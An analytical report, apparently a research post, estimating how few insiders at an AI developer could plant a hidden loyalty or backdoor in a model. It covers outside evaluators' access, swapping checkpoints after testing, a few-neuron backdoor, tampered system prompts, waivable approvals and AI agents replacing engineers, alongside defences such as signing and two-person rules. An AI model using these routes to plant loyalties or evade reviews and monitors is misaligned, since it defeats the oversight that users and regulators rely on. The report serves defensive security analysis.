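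OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and said it could block a launch over deception, unreliability or personality, even on the basis of testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to the judgement of staff who talk to the model. If OpenAI follows this policy, an evaluator's unease can stop a release, though the company still decides how much unease is enough to do so.

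### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have less reason than employees to fear the company's leaders, though they have usually seen much less. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like that of its own employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. These included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

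Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a team of six with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

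Two other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is arranging work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team's first report from inside the company, covers research automation and doesn't examine whom Anthropic's models favour. The report was heavily redacted, but METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk. If an assessor found signs of a hidden loyalty in confidential training data, the public might similarly get the conclusion without the evidence.

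OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire makes tools for examining their internal activity.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to |
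| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitors that watch for it | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says they don't have the access Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors examine. Transluce also says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not "employee-like", although it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment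 in early 2027.

The limits on talking to staff may matter most for detecting a hidden loyalty, because an employee given a strange order about training data might want to tell an outside evaluator in private. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The assessors also can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

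Another restriction covers what Apollo learns from staff. According to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and it can explain publicly how any restriction affected its conclusions.

None of the four assessments, as described, specifically tests for loyalty to a named principal. Apollo's comes closest because it covers whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which a model might do if an engineer had secretly added a loyalty. But if the company's leaders had ordered the loyalty, the model would arguably be carrying out the developer's intentions, and a test for disobedience could miss it.

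The evaluators' access may be more useful than the questions they have agreed to ask. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training as well as finished models, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will see some of the training data and records of interventions in training. A large set of examples that favours one person would stand out to anyone who opened it. Much depends on whether the evaluators can choose which data to see. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers.

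Transluce's complete findings will also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's staff can take disputes directly to that committee without going through the executives who run the company. The terms that the companies and evaluators have described cover what outsiders may see and publish, but none appears to let an outsider stop a release.

### When an evaluator's judgement counts

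An evaluator is a detector if their work gives them a realistic chance of noticing the loyalty. Targeted tests, long open-ended audits and access to the training data can all provide that chance, but a mathematics test does not, however careful the evaluator is. The evaluator also has to examine the model that the company will release. If someone can alter or replace the model after the tests, even the results of an excellent audit may not apply to the released version.

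An evaluator is also a gatekeeper only if a rule holds up the release until someone resolves their objection. Before May 2025, OpenAI's safety testers could block a release over some dangerous answers, while the staff who judged personality could only advise. METR has the right to publish without a veto from Anthropic. This may make a release embarrassing or lead customers and regulators to ask questions, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model.

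Many evaluators are not in a position to detect or block a hidden loyalty. Someone who measures coding skill can approve their part of the release in good faith without learning whom the model serves. Much the same is true of a red team that looks only for weapons advice.

An evaluator could still take part knowingly, for example by leaving a suspicious result out of a report. This would help most if one team ran the only test likely to find the loyalty and nobody else saw the transcripts. It would help much less if outside evaluators had the same data, since they might find the result themselves. Recruiting an evaluator also adds a person who could expose the plan, and it may be unnecessary, since in AuditBench even an honest auditor looking for a planted behaviour usually failed to find it through ordinary conversation alone.

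## Who can change or replace a model once it has been trained?

Someone can change a model after its last test without help from the teams that trained it. Release engineers, infrastructure administrators and security staff handle the finished weights, and at a poorly protected company one of them acting alone could probably replace the approved model. The public would then be using a model that the evaluators had not examined. At a well-protected company, the same person would have to recruit or deceive at least one colleague.

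### From storage to users

A finished checkpoint is a set of very large files in a storage system. Staff probably refer to it by an identifier, such as a model name with a date, which points to the files' location. The service answers users' messages with whichever checkpoint its settings specify. The model a user gets therefore depends on both the settings and the contents of the files.

| Step | Who probably does the work | What they could alter |
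|---|---|---|
| Storage | Infrastructure staff | The files of any checkpoint they have permission to overwrite |
| Selection | Owners of the final run | Which checkpoint goes forward for approval |
| Approval | Executives and safety committees | The decision, but not the weights unless they also have technical access |
| Promotion | Release engineers | The setting that tells the service which checkpoint to load |
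| Serving | Release engineers and infrastructure staff | The copies in use and the software that runs them |
| System prompt | Product staff and release engineers | The standing instructions for every conversation |
| Later updates | Training teams, then everyone above | Any of these things again |

The access in this table is again a guess based on what each job requires. Security staff have no row because they decide what each account can do across all the steps. Someone who can grant permissions can also grant them to themselves, unless another person has to agree.

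The people who approve a release may not notice that a model has been altered, because they mostly deal with names and summaries. For example, an executive agrees to release "candidate 14" after reading its test results. They don't open the model's files, and they couldn't learn anything from the billions of numbers inside if they did. If someone has overwritten candidate 14 since the tests, the executive will approve the altered version in good faith.

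Serving a model creates more opportunities to change it. Engineers copy the weights onto many machines and may convert them to a more compact format to make the model run faster. The files in use can therefore differ from those that evaluators tested, even when nobody has tampered with them. Many developers also run their models on cloud companies' infrastructure, according to Anthropic's post *Frontier model security*, so some of the people with administrative access may work for another company.

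The system prompt is the easiest part to change because it is ordinary text. An employee can rewrite it in minutes, and the change affects every conversation that uses it, though a company may use different prompts for different products, so one edit might not reach all its users. Colleagues can easily check the prompt. Banerjee argued in 2025 that a secret loyalty written into a prompt in plain language was implausible, since whoever added it would have to keep nearly everyone else from reading the prompt. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that a tampered prompt could activate a backdoor already in the weights, which is a reason to check the prompt and the weights together.

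Every later update sends a new checkpoint along the same path. If small updates or emergency fixes go through a quicker procedure than flagship releases, the model is only as well protected as that procedure makes it.

### Tying the tests to the model in use

If someone replaces a model's weights after testing, the test results no longer apply. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap attack and think the most promising defence is to sign checkpoints and verify them at each stage of development.

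The defence starts with a hash, the same kind of short code that can reveal changes to a model specification. Suppose evaluators test weights *W* and record their code, *H(W)*. Before a server loads some weights *W′*, it computes their code too, and goes ahead only if

$$H(W') = H(W)$$

With a 256-bit hash, the chance that two given files share a code by accident is about 1 in $2^{256}$, or 1 in $10^{77}$. A match therefore makes it practically certain that the files are identical.

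This doesn't help if the attacker can also replace the recorded code. To prevent that, someone at the company can add a digital signature to the approved code using a secret key, and each server checks the signature with the matching public key. A person who can overwrite the files but lacks the secret key can't produce a valid signature for the altered version.

If a storage administrator replaces an approved checkpoint, servers that check signatures won't load the replacement unless the administrator also holds the signing key. The company therefore needs a two-person rule for signing, which protects the model only if the second signer confirms that the checkpoint's identifying code matches the one in the evaluators' report. The administrator might instead switch off the signature check. The company then depends on an access log that the administrator can't edit and that someone reads.

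A stored original is most useful once people suspect a problem. They can compare the served model with it to see which weights changed, while a hash shows only that something changed. The company can also go back to the original, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers periodically check the hashes of served models, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They would also require several people to authorise each deployment and someone independent to confirm that the served model matches the authorised checkpoint. A log would record who approved the model, what tests it had undergone and how it was supposed to behave.

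These measures show only that a model is the one the company approved. If a data editor had already added a hidden loyalty during fine-tuning, the company would sign that model, store it safely and serve it unchanged. Compact copies also need their own signatures and a record of which checkpoint they came from. Otherwise the codes won't match, and staff may get used to ignoring the warnings.

Signatures are also less useful during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed code to compare them with. A developer could save a snapshot at every step, but the files would soon become unmanageable. For a model with a trillion weights that each take up two bytes, 10,000 snapshots would need

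$$10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \times 10^{4} = 2 \times 10^{16} \text{ bytes}$$

or 20 petabytes, before adding the training data and settings for each step. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge this problem and suggest research into training runs that auditors could repeat exactly. They also concede that many of their proposed controls would slow employees down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

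### What the developers have published

Developers have mostly written about preventing the theft of model weights. A thief has to copy the weights and get them out of the company's systems, but someone can alter a model without removing its weights. Some controls hinder both theft and alteration, while others only hinder theft.

Anthropic introduced stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) presents the security measures as a way to stop attackers from stealing weights. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, reports more than 100 controls and names several. The last column of this table gives a judgement based on how each control works.

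| Anthropic's control | What it does | Would it hinder alteration? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party authorisation for access to weights | Makes a second person agree before someone gets access | Yes, if it covers permission to change the weights |
| Enhanced change management | Makes staff follow a set procedure when they change systems | Probably, if it covers weights and release settings |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets computers run only approved programs | Partly, because someone can misuse an approved program |
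| Egress bandwidth controls | Limit how fast data can leave the secure environment | No, because the altered weights don't have to leave |

Two-party authorisation has the most effect on how many people would have to be involved. The announcement refers to "model weight access", which could mean reading the weights, changing them or both. If one engineer could change the weights after a colleague had approved only a routine request to read them, the control would protect against tampering much less than its name suggests.

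Anthropic's *Frontier model security* describes a stricter design, in which nobody has permanent access to the environments most critical to the live service. Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it, give a business reason and accept a time limit. This would make it harder to alter a model as well as to steal one. The coworker might believe a false reason, but the company could question the coworker about it later.

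In the same 2023 post, Anthropic said it was adopting two-party controls and two sets of software security practices, SSDF and SLSA. SSDF is a US government framework for developing software securely. SLSA covers how software is built and includes records of where it came from, so it addresses tampering directly. Both were designed for code, and a company has to extend them to weights and training data before they can protect a model in the same way.

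An earlier version of Anthropic's published safety policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, covered basic insider risk but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. Its controls may therefore not have been designed to stop some of the people best able to replace a model unnoticed. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

The 2025 protections also depended on how much a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reserved the right to turn them off if it found that a model was below the relevant threshold. That makes sense for preventing weapons misuse, but a model below the threshold could still draft a minister's briefings.

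OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) likewise emphasises keeping weights from leaving the company. It says that more than one person must approve access to the storage for research weights, and that several people must approve code before it joins the version OpenAI deploys, which protects the code against changes by a single employee. As with Anthropic, it is less clear whether every change to the weights themselves needs a second approval.

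Google has published a defence against insiders who alter software. When software is deployed on Borg, the system that runs Google's computing clusters, Binary Authorization for Borg checks that staff have properly reviewed and authorised the code and configuration. Google designed the check for software in general, so it may or may not cover the weights of a model like Gemini. The security part of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks from AI models, mainly addresses theft of weights.

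California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Anthropic's *Compliance framework SB53* says that the company's framework covers the protection of weights. But a company could meet the law's requirement without revealing who can change a checkpoint, and it has a security reason to limit what it discloses.

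According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised modification of weights that leads to harm. Adding a loyalty that hadn't yet had any noticeable effect might not qualify. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition that includes any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a covered model's weights, apparently whether or not it has caused harm. Neither definition clearly covers a change that the company's leadership authorised.

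### A very small edit to the weights

According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that someone could add a backdoor to a model by altering fewer than ten of its neurons, the units that make up a neural network, without retraining it. The model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations, but when a chosen condition arose, such as a change of date, an agent running on it would carry out an attacker's command.

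The method requires the ability to modify the stored weights, which an attacker could gain through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that Microsoft therefore considers both the models companies develop in-house and those they download to be at risk. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the method outside research.

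The demonstration is good evidence that one person with the right access could add some kinds of hidden behaviour. That person wouldn't need training data, a large computing cluster, or help from the data or reward teams. It doesn't show that one employee at a frontier developer has the necessary access, or that an altered model would get past the company's controls.

Microsoft's edit left the model's ordinary behaviour intact, so a company couldn't rely on a drop in performance to reveal it. This weakens Banerjee and Aarne's reason for treating direct edits to weights as a lesser threat, which was that they expected such edits to be easy to detect. Their examples were crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, and noise makes a model noticeably worse than the saved checkpoints.

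Comparing the model with its original weights would reveal the researchers' edit, which made large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after every update. The comparison works only if the original is trustworthy and the attacker can't overwrite it, so the company should keep it where release staff can't change it.

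Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when told to look for them. But Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an agent would catch edits an attacker had designed to evade it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, agrees that no scan can prove a model is safe.

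Microsoft is working on defences for Foundry, its platform for building and running AI applications. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) that these include checks on where a model came from and cryptographic signatures to confirm that nobody has changed it. They would protect a model from being changed or replaced between its publisher and its user, but wouldn't show whether the publisher had been honest.

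The edit produces a simple backdoor, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens to a conditional instruction. A broad loyalty would require much more. A model broadly loyal to a minister, for example, would have to recognise that an unfamiliar budget proposal threatened the minister's position and decide how to respond. Nobody has shown that changing a few neurons could produce that kind of judgement.

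A fixed trigger can still do serious damage, especially if an agent has access to files and passwords. In Microsoft's example, the command downloads and runs the attacker's code, so the attacker can decide later what it does. But the attacker then makes the decisions that a broadly loyal model would make on its own.

### Getting an altered model adopted

An altered copy of a model has little effect if nobody uses it. In 2025 Banerjee called adoption the key bottleneck for someone trying to create a secretly loyal AI. He focused mainly on the model a company's own staff use for their work, because a secretly loyal model in that role might be able to influence its successors.

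Banerjee considered two broad ways an altered model could come into use. An attacker could tamper with the storage system, or persuade colleagues to adopt the model openly without telling them about the loyalty. He thought both would be difficult and likely to expose the attacker. His best guess was that persuasion would be easier, although colleagues would need a reason to prefer the new model, such as better performance.

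The argument is strongest for a researcher who isn't involved in the official release. They may be able to fine-tune their own copy of a model in an afternoon, but that doesn't give them control over which model everyone else uses. Replacing the main model takes a lot of work, so Banerjee thinks a company is unlikely to adopt one team's version without broad agreement.

Someone who owns the final run may not need to do any more persuading, because colleagues already expect to adopt that person's checkpoint. An attacker could also avoid having to persuade colleagues by making a small edit like Microsoft's to a model the company has already adopted, but would then have to get past signatures and comparisons with the original. The main obstacle may therefore be other people or the company's technical controls, depending on where in the process the attacker works.

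Banerjee proposed having independent teams review and approve each promotion, keeping a record that nobody can alter, and holding regular audits afterwards, some by outsiders. A company could also require several teams to contribute their methods to every new main model. This would make it harder for one team to get its own version adopted, but whoever combined the contributions would still need supervision.

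### Unauthorised changes at xAI and ByteDance

The three publicly known incidents are useful evidence about how many people it takes to make an unauthorised change and how others find out, although none involved training a hidden loyalty into a model. Two concerned xAI's system prompts, and one concerned disruption to training at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

According to xAI, a single employee made the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt. Babuschkin said the person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Elon Musk wasn't involved, that xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should".

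A single xAI employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner. Babuschkin's account doesn't mention any required review.

The second change came three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that an unauthorised modification to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

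This time there was a review process, but xAI said someone had "circumvented" it. The company didn't explain how, or say how many people took part. Many people came to blame a "rogue employee", but in VentureBeat's account that phrase comes from a joking reply Grok gave a user. A model has no special information about who edited its prompt, so the reply isn't evidence that one person acted alone.

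Users again noticed the problem first, because the answers were so strange. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI investigated and reversed the change. The company promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* notes that xAI had given a similar explanation in February.

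Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in presenting the changes as unauthorised. Even if they are accurate, the second incident shows that employees can bypass a review process unless the software blocks unreviewed changes.

In October 2024 ByteDance announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. The company was responding to rumours on Chinese social media, some of which claimed that the disruption had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

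ByteDance attributed the interference to that one intern and later sued them for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Its public statement didn't explain what review the intern's changes had gone through. The intern is accused of sabotage, which tends to draw attention because experiments fail and colleagues want to know why. Someone adding a hidden loyalty would need the model to keep working well, so their colleagues would have much less reason to investigate.

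## Which roles are strictly necessary, and what changes the number?

A secretly loyal model reaches the public only if someone changes the model and the changed version is deployed. By xAI's account, a single employee did both when they edited Grok's prompt in February 2025. Changing the weights usually involves more people. How many of them would have to be accomplices depends on what each can do and how closely they check the change.

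A data editor, a reward engineer and a storage administrator do different work, but any of them may be able to change how a model behaves, so job titles don't settle which roles are strictly necessary.

Two functions are always necessary: giving the model the hidden loyalty and getting the altered model into use. People who approve the model matter only if the release needs their approval and they would recognise the loyalty. People who might notice it matter only if someone would act on their reports. Everyone else can work on the model without knowing about the loyalty.

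### Counting the minimum

A path to release is a series of steps that begins with a change to the model and ends with people using the changed version. Each step needs a permission, such as permission to add training data or to approve a checkpoint. Honest colleagues will unknowingly carry out some of the steps, as when somebody launches a scheduled training run without reading every file in it. The remaining steps need a knowing participant. The minimum number of knowing participants is the size of the smallest group whose permissions cover all the remaining steps on at least one path.

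In symbols, let $R(p)$ be the remaining steps on path $p$, and let $A_i$ be the steps that person $i$ has permission to carry out. Then

$$N = \min_{p}\ \min\Big\{\,|S| \;:\; R(p) \subseteq \bigcup_{i \in S} A_i \Big\}$$

where $S$ is any group of people and $|S|$ is its size. There is one further condition. If a rule demands a second person, one employee can't fill both places, even if they have both permissions.

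This count leaves out unwitting contributors and any principal who has no part in the work. If a foreign government bribes one engineer, the minimum inside the company can still be one, even though several officials abroad know about the plan.

The number of people who could notice is a separate figure and usually a much larger one. Suppose an engineer needs no accomplice, but fifty colleagues each have a 2% chance of spotting something odd and reporting it. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one of them would do so is

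$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The minimum is one engineer, though an engineer acting alone would probably fail. The chance of being caught would be lower than if colleagues' checks were independent, because colleagues who look at the same tables of scores tend to miss the same things. Some of the disagreement about how many people a hidden loyalty would take comes from confusing the minimum with the number needed to make success likely.

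A minimum number of people worked out from official permissions could also be too high, because some insiders can do more than those permissions show. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, apply lessons from personnel security to AI systems and note that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. For example, an engineer who has changed teams twice may still be able to open the old teams' files. Some insiders also have authority over other people, which a list of file permissions doesn't include.

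### An invented company

This example uses a fictional company with simpler procedures than a real developer would have. An engineer can add training data and launch the final run. A data reviewer approves changes to the data, and a release manager approves checkpoints for promotion. The chief executive can't do the technical work. We assume for now that nobody can alter the weights after training.

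| Arrangement | Who would have to know | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No independent review | The engineer | 1 |
| Both approvals required, but both people approve unread | The engineer | 1 |
| The data reviewer would recognise the change; the release manager sees only test scores | The engineer and the data reviewer | 2 |
| Both would recognise the change | The engineer, the data reviewer and the release manager | 3 |
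| Both would recognise the change, but the chief executive can waive both approvals | The engineer and the chief executive | 2 |

With no independent review, one skilled insider is enough. If two other people must separately approve the data and the model's promotion, and both would recognise what the insider has done, the insider has to recruit them both, so three people must know. If the same two people approve without reading, the insider doesn't have to tell them anything, and the minimum is one again. An outsider who saw only the company's written procedures couldn't tell these last two cases apart.

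Two people are enough if the chief executive can waive approvals, because the executive and the engineer can then bypass both reviewers, however careful they are. The executive still can't act alone, because someone has to do the technical work. If the engineer believed an innocent explanation for that work, only the executive would know about the hidden loyalty. This is less plausible when the engineer writes the training examples, since anyone who writes them can see whom they favour.

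### Which control adds the most people?

In this company, the most valuable change is to have the two existing approvers properly review what they approve. If nobody can waive their approvals, this raises the minimum number of people needed from one to three. If the chief executive can waive them, it raises the minimum only to two, and removing the waiver power then raises it to three. Removing that power first would not raise the minimum, because an engineer whose colleagues approve changes without reading them doesn't need a waiver. Adding a third approver who doesn't review the changes wouldn't raise it either.

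"Would recognise the change" is really a matter of degree. Suppose the engineer adds 60,000 examples, the size of the loyalty dataset in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, to a final mix of ten million. A reviewer who reads 100 examples at random sees at least one of the engineer's with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{100} \approx 0.45$$

and a reviewer who reads 500 does so with probability 0.95. Seeing an example isn't the same as recognising it, because a single mildly favourable answer may look harmless. But a language model can read far more than 500 examples and compare them. Lamerton and Roger call this kind of monitoring a primary line of defence, although the examples in their own test were unusually blatant. Their black-box audits of finished models did poorly even when auditors knew the principal. On that evidence, a company that can afford one more serious check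 should probably spend it on the data.

The analysis so far assumed that nobody could change the weights after training. If a storage administrator acting alone can overwrite the approved checkpoint, there is a second path, and whichever path needs fewer people sets the company's minimum.

| Controls in place | Minimum through the data | Minimum through the weights | Minimum for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
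| None that work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful reviews of data and promotion, which the executive can waive | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus an informed second approval for changes to weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, but nobody can waive anything | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, plus an informed third approval for changes to weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, the company has two careful reviews, but the minimum is still one person because the administrator can bypass both. The control that adds the most people therefore depends on which path is currently easiest, and a company can find that out only by listing its paths. Likewise, excellent signing procedures don't raise the minimum if any one of thirty engineers can edit a training dataset.

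Published security standards mostly deal with the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for developers that expect very capable attackers, adapts a US government control that requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. For operations on weights, one of the two must be a designated custodian. The standard justifies the rule partly on the grounds that private companies are limited in what they can learn about their staff through vetting. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turned against their employer only after joining, which is another reason to be wary of relying on vetting when hiring.

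The government guidance that the standard reproduces also suggests rotating who approves changes, to make collusion harder. Rotation leaves the minimum at two, since the engineer still needs only one accomplice per change. But if three people take turns unpredictably, that accomplice will be on duty only a third of the time. The engineer must then wait, recruit more people or risk having an honest reviewer check the change.

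The same guidance tells organisations to consider emergencies, when waiting for a second person could be dangerous. OpenAI's staff, for example, had good reason to hurry when they changed ChatGPT's prompt on a Sunday night to make it less flattering. But an emergency exception waives the requirement for a second person, so if one person can declare the emergency, the minimum number of people needed may fall to one while it lasts.

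### How few people would be enough in practice?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, considers leaders within AI companies the most likely source of a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives may influence internal reviews, and that junior staff attract less attention than an executive doing something unusual. They still rate insiders as only moderately likely attackers, behind nation-states, although a state might well work through an insider. These judgments are based on what authority and access usually allow, not on anyone's actual permissions, and neither report estimates how few people would be enough.

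Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, is more specific about roles in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He thinks the people best placed to plant a hidden loyalty are those in post-training who shape a model's personality and goals. Ideally, they would also have the team that tests for misalignment on their side, but he doesn't think they would strictly need it. His view fits the evidence that honest auditors often miss a planted behaviour. He also says companies should keep the details of their tests away from the people who train the models. Both he and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, admit that they don't know how the companies organise these teams.

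The number of teams that work on a large model is one good reason to expect a conspiracy to need more people, but extra teams raise the minimum only if they check one another's work. If they don't, each new team may just add people who could act alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the production of a large model "an immense effort from many teams" and treats this as a security problem because it gives many people access to the weights. Its first remedy is least privilege, which means giving access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it.

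Continued training is another reason, since it may weaken a loyalty added early. The evidence on persistence suggests that this is a bigger obstacle for an insider on an early team than for one who can act late.

Whoever plants the loyalty would also need to check that it works. Davidson thinks a well-hidden loyalty would be very hard to get away with at present. Models are unreliable and their personalities somewhat haphazard, so the person responsible couldn't be sure how one would behave once millions of people were using it. The company keeps records of its training data, and employees might run their own tests. Someone could also invent a better test five years later and run it on the stored weights.

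*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats reliability as a smaller problem, predicting that training a loyalty without side effects will remain fairly straightforward as models improve. But this prediction rests on two experiments conducted outside any frontier developer's training process.

Checking the model doesn't obviously require another conspirator. Whoever changed it can usually talk to it themselves, which creates transcripts and log entries but involves no one else. Most of Davidson's obstacles similarly make it more likely that someone will notice, without raising the minimum number of conspirators.

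This helps resolve an apparent contradiction in the Forethought report, which treats a single executive as a serious threat but also says that secretly adding a loyalty to a prominent model "would currently be very difficult" without anyone noticing. The report describes this as difficult partly because others might notice and partly because such training took a lot of technical work in April 2025. Lamerton and Roger's two-person experiment has since weakened the argument about technical work, at least for narrow loyalties, but it doesn't address the risk of detection.

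AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario in which a chief executive needs only a few compliant employees. It is not evidence, but its notes give useful reasons for both larger and smaller groups. A larger group has more combined access and leaves fewer outsiders who might blow the whistle. But capable AI may make human allies unnecessary, and many of today's prominent dictators seem to have relied on helpers who knew little of the overall plan. One could add that every accomplice is also a possible informant. If each independently had a 10% chance of talking, a group of three would have a 27% chance of exposure from within, so an insider who could act alone would have a strong reason to do so.

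One person could quite plausibly be enough to instill a narrow loyalty at a developer with weak controls. That conclusion doesn't extend to a broad loyalty that governs how a model acts across politics, business and programming. Nobody has publicly built one in a frontier model, so the technical work could require a team.

### When AI agents can do the engineer's work

The hypothetical chief executive couldn't do the technical work and so needed an engineer. Forethought expects AI to remove that need. If a company's AI agents can carry out all of AI development, an executive could instruct them instead, and the minimum would fall from two people to one. No employee would have to agree, and few employees might be left who watched the work closely enough to object.

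The report says this depends on AI far more advanced than the systems of early 2025. Agents now do much of the work, including writing most research code, but people still direct and approve it. The executive would also need an account that gave agents access to the training data and the weights. A chief executive wouldn't have such an account at a company that followed the principle of least privilege.

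One response is to train models to refuse to help. Forethought recommends that a model specification forbid helping anyone add a secret loyalty or bypass the company's security. A model that refused reliably would raise the minimum back to two people, because the executive would need an engineer again.

It is hard to make AI models reliably refuse to help create hidden loyalties, because safety researchers have legitimate reasons to ask for similar help. AuditBench trained 56 models with hidden behaviours so that others could practise finding them. Forethought suggests allowing such work by default, then logging it and comparing it with the requester's official duties. Alternatively, a model could help only after several people had approved the request. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more approvals, since they are more likely to produce something that others can't detect.

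Using helpful-only models, which developers use internally without the usual guardrails, would get around all of this. Forethought proposes allowing access only through systems that record every session, requiring several people's permission, or not training such models at all. Not training them would create difficulties for evaluators who rely on them to measure dangerous skills.

Forethought also wants different human teams to keep control of different stages of development even after AI could do all the work. The company would then be paying people partly for their ability to refuse. Forethought accepts that these safeguards can reduce productivity and that leaders will be tempted to drop the ones that reduce it most, so it emphasizes keeping that loss small.

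### Who can refuse a chief executive?

A rule binds an executive only if someone can enforce it against them. Forethought says that security must hold against "even the most senior insiders", and Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. Those cases show that a company's leadership can be the problem, but not how few people at an AI company it would take to give a model a hidden loyalty.

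A board of directors usually has the clearest authority, because it can dismiss the chief executive. Forethought recommends strong, independent boards for this reason. But directors learn about the company largely from its executives, and they won't find a suspicious file in a training dataset. They are more useful in advance, when they can rule that nobody, including the chief executive, may waive certain approvals, and insist on hearing directly from the people who give them. OpenAI has a partial version of this, an arrangement that lets Transluce take disputes directly to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

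Security staff are much closer to the files, but they work for the executive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a dedicated team that continuously supervises who has access to which systems and how they use that access. Such a team can constrain an executive only if it also monitors executives and can report what it finds to someone other than that executive.

Technical enforcement gives these employees some protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests splitting secret keys so that no single person holds enough to authorise an operation. If the software requires two keyholders, the executive can't simply order an exception. They have to persuade a keyholder or replace one, and anyone they replace could reveal what happened. Forethought also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and secure channels for their reports.

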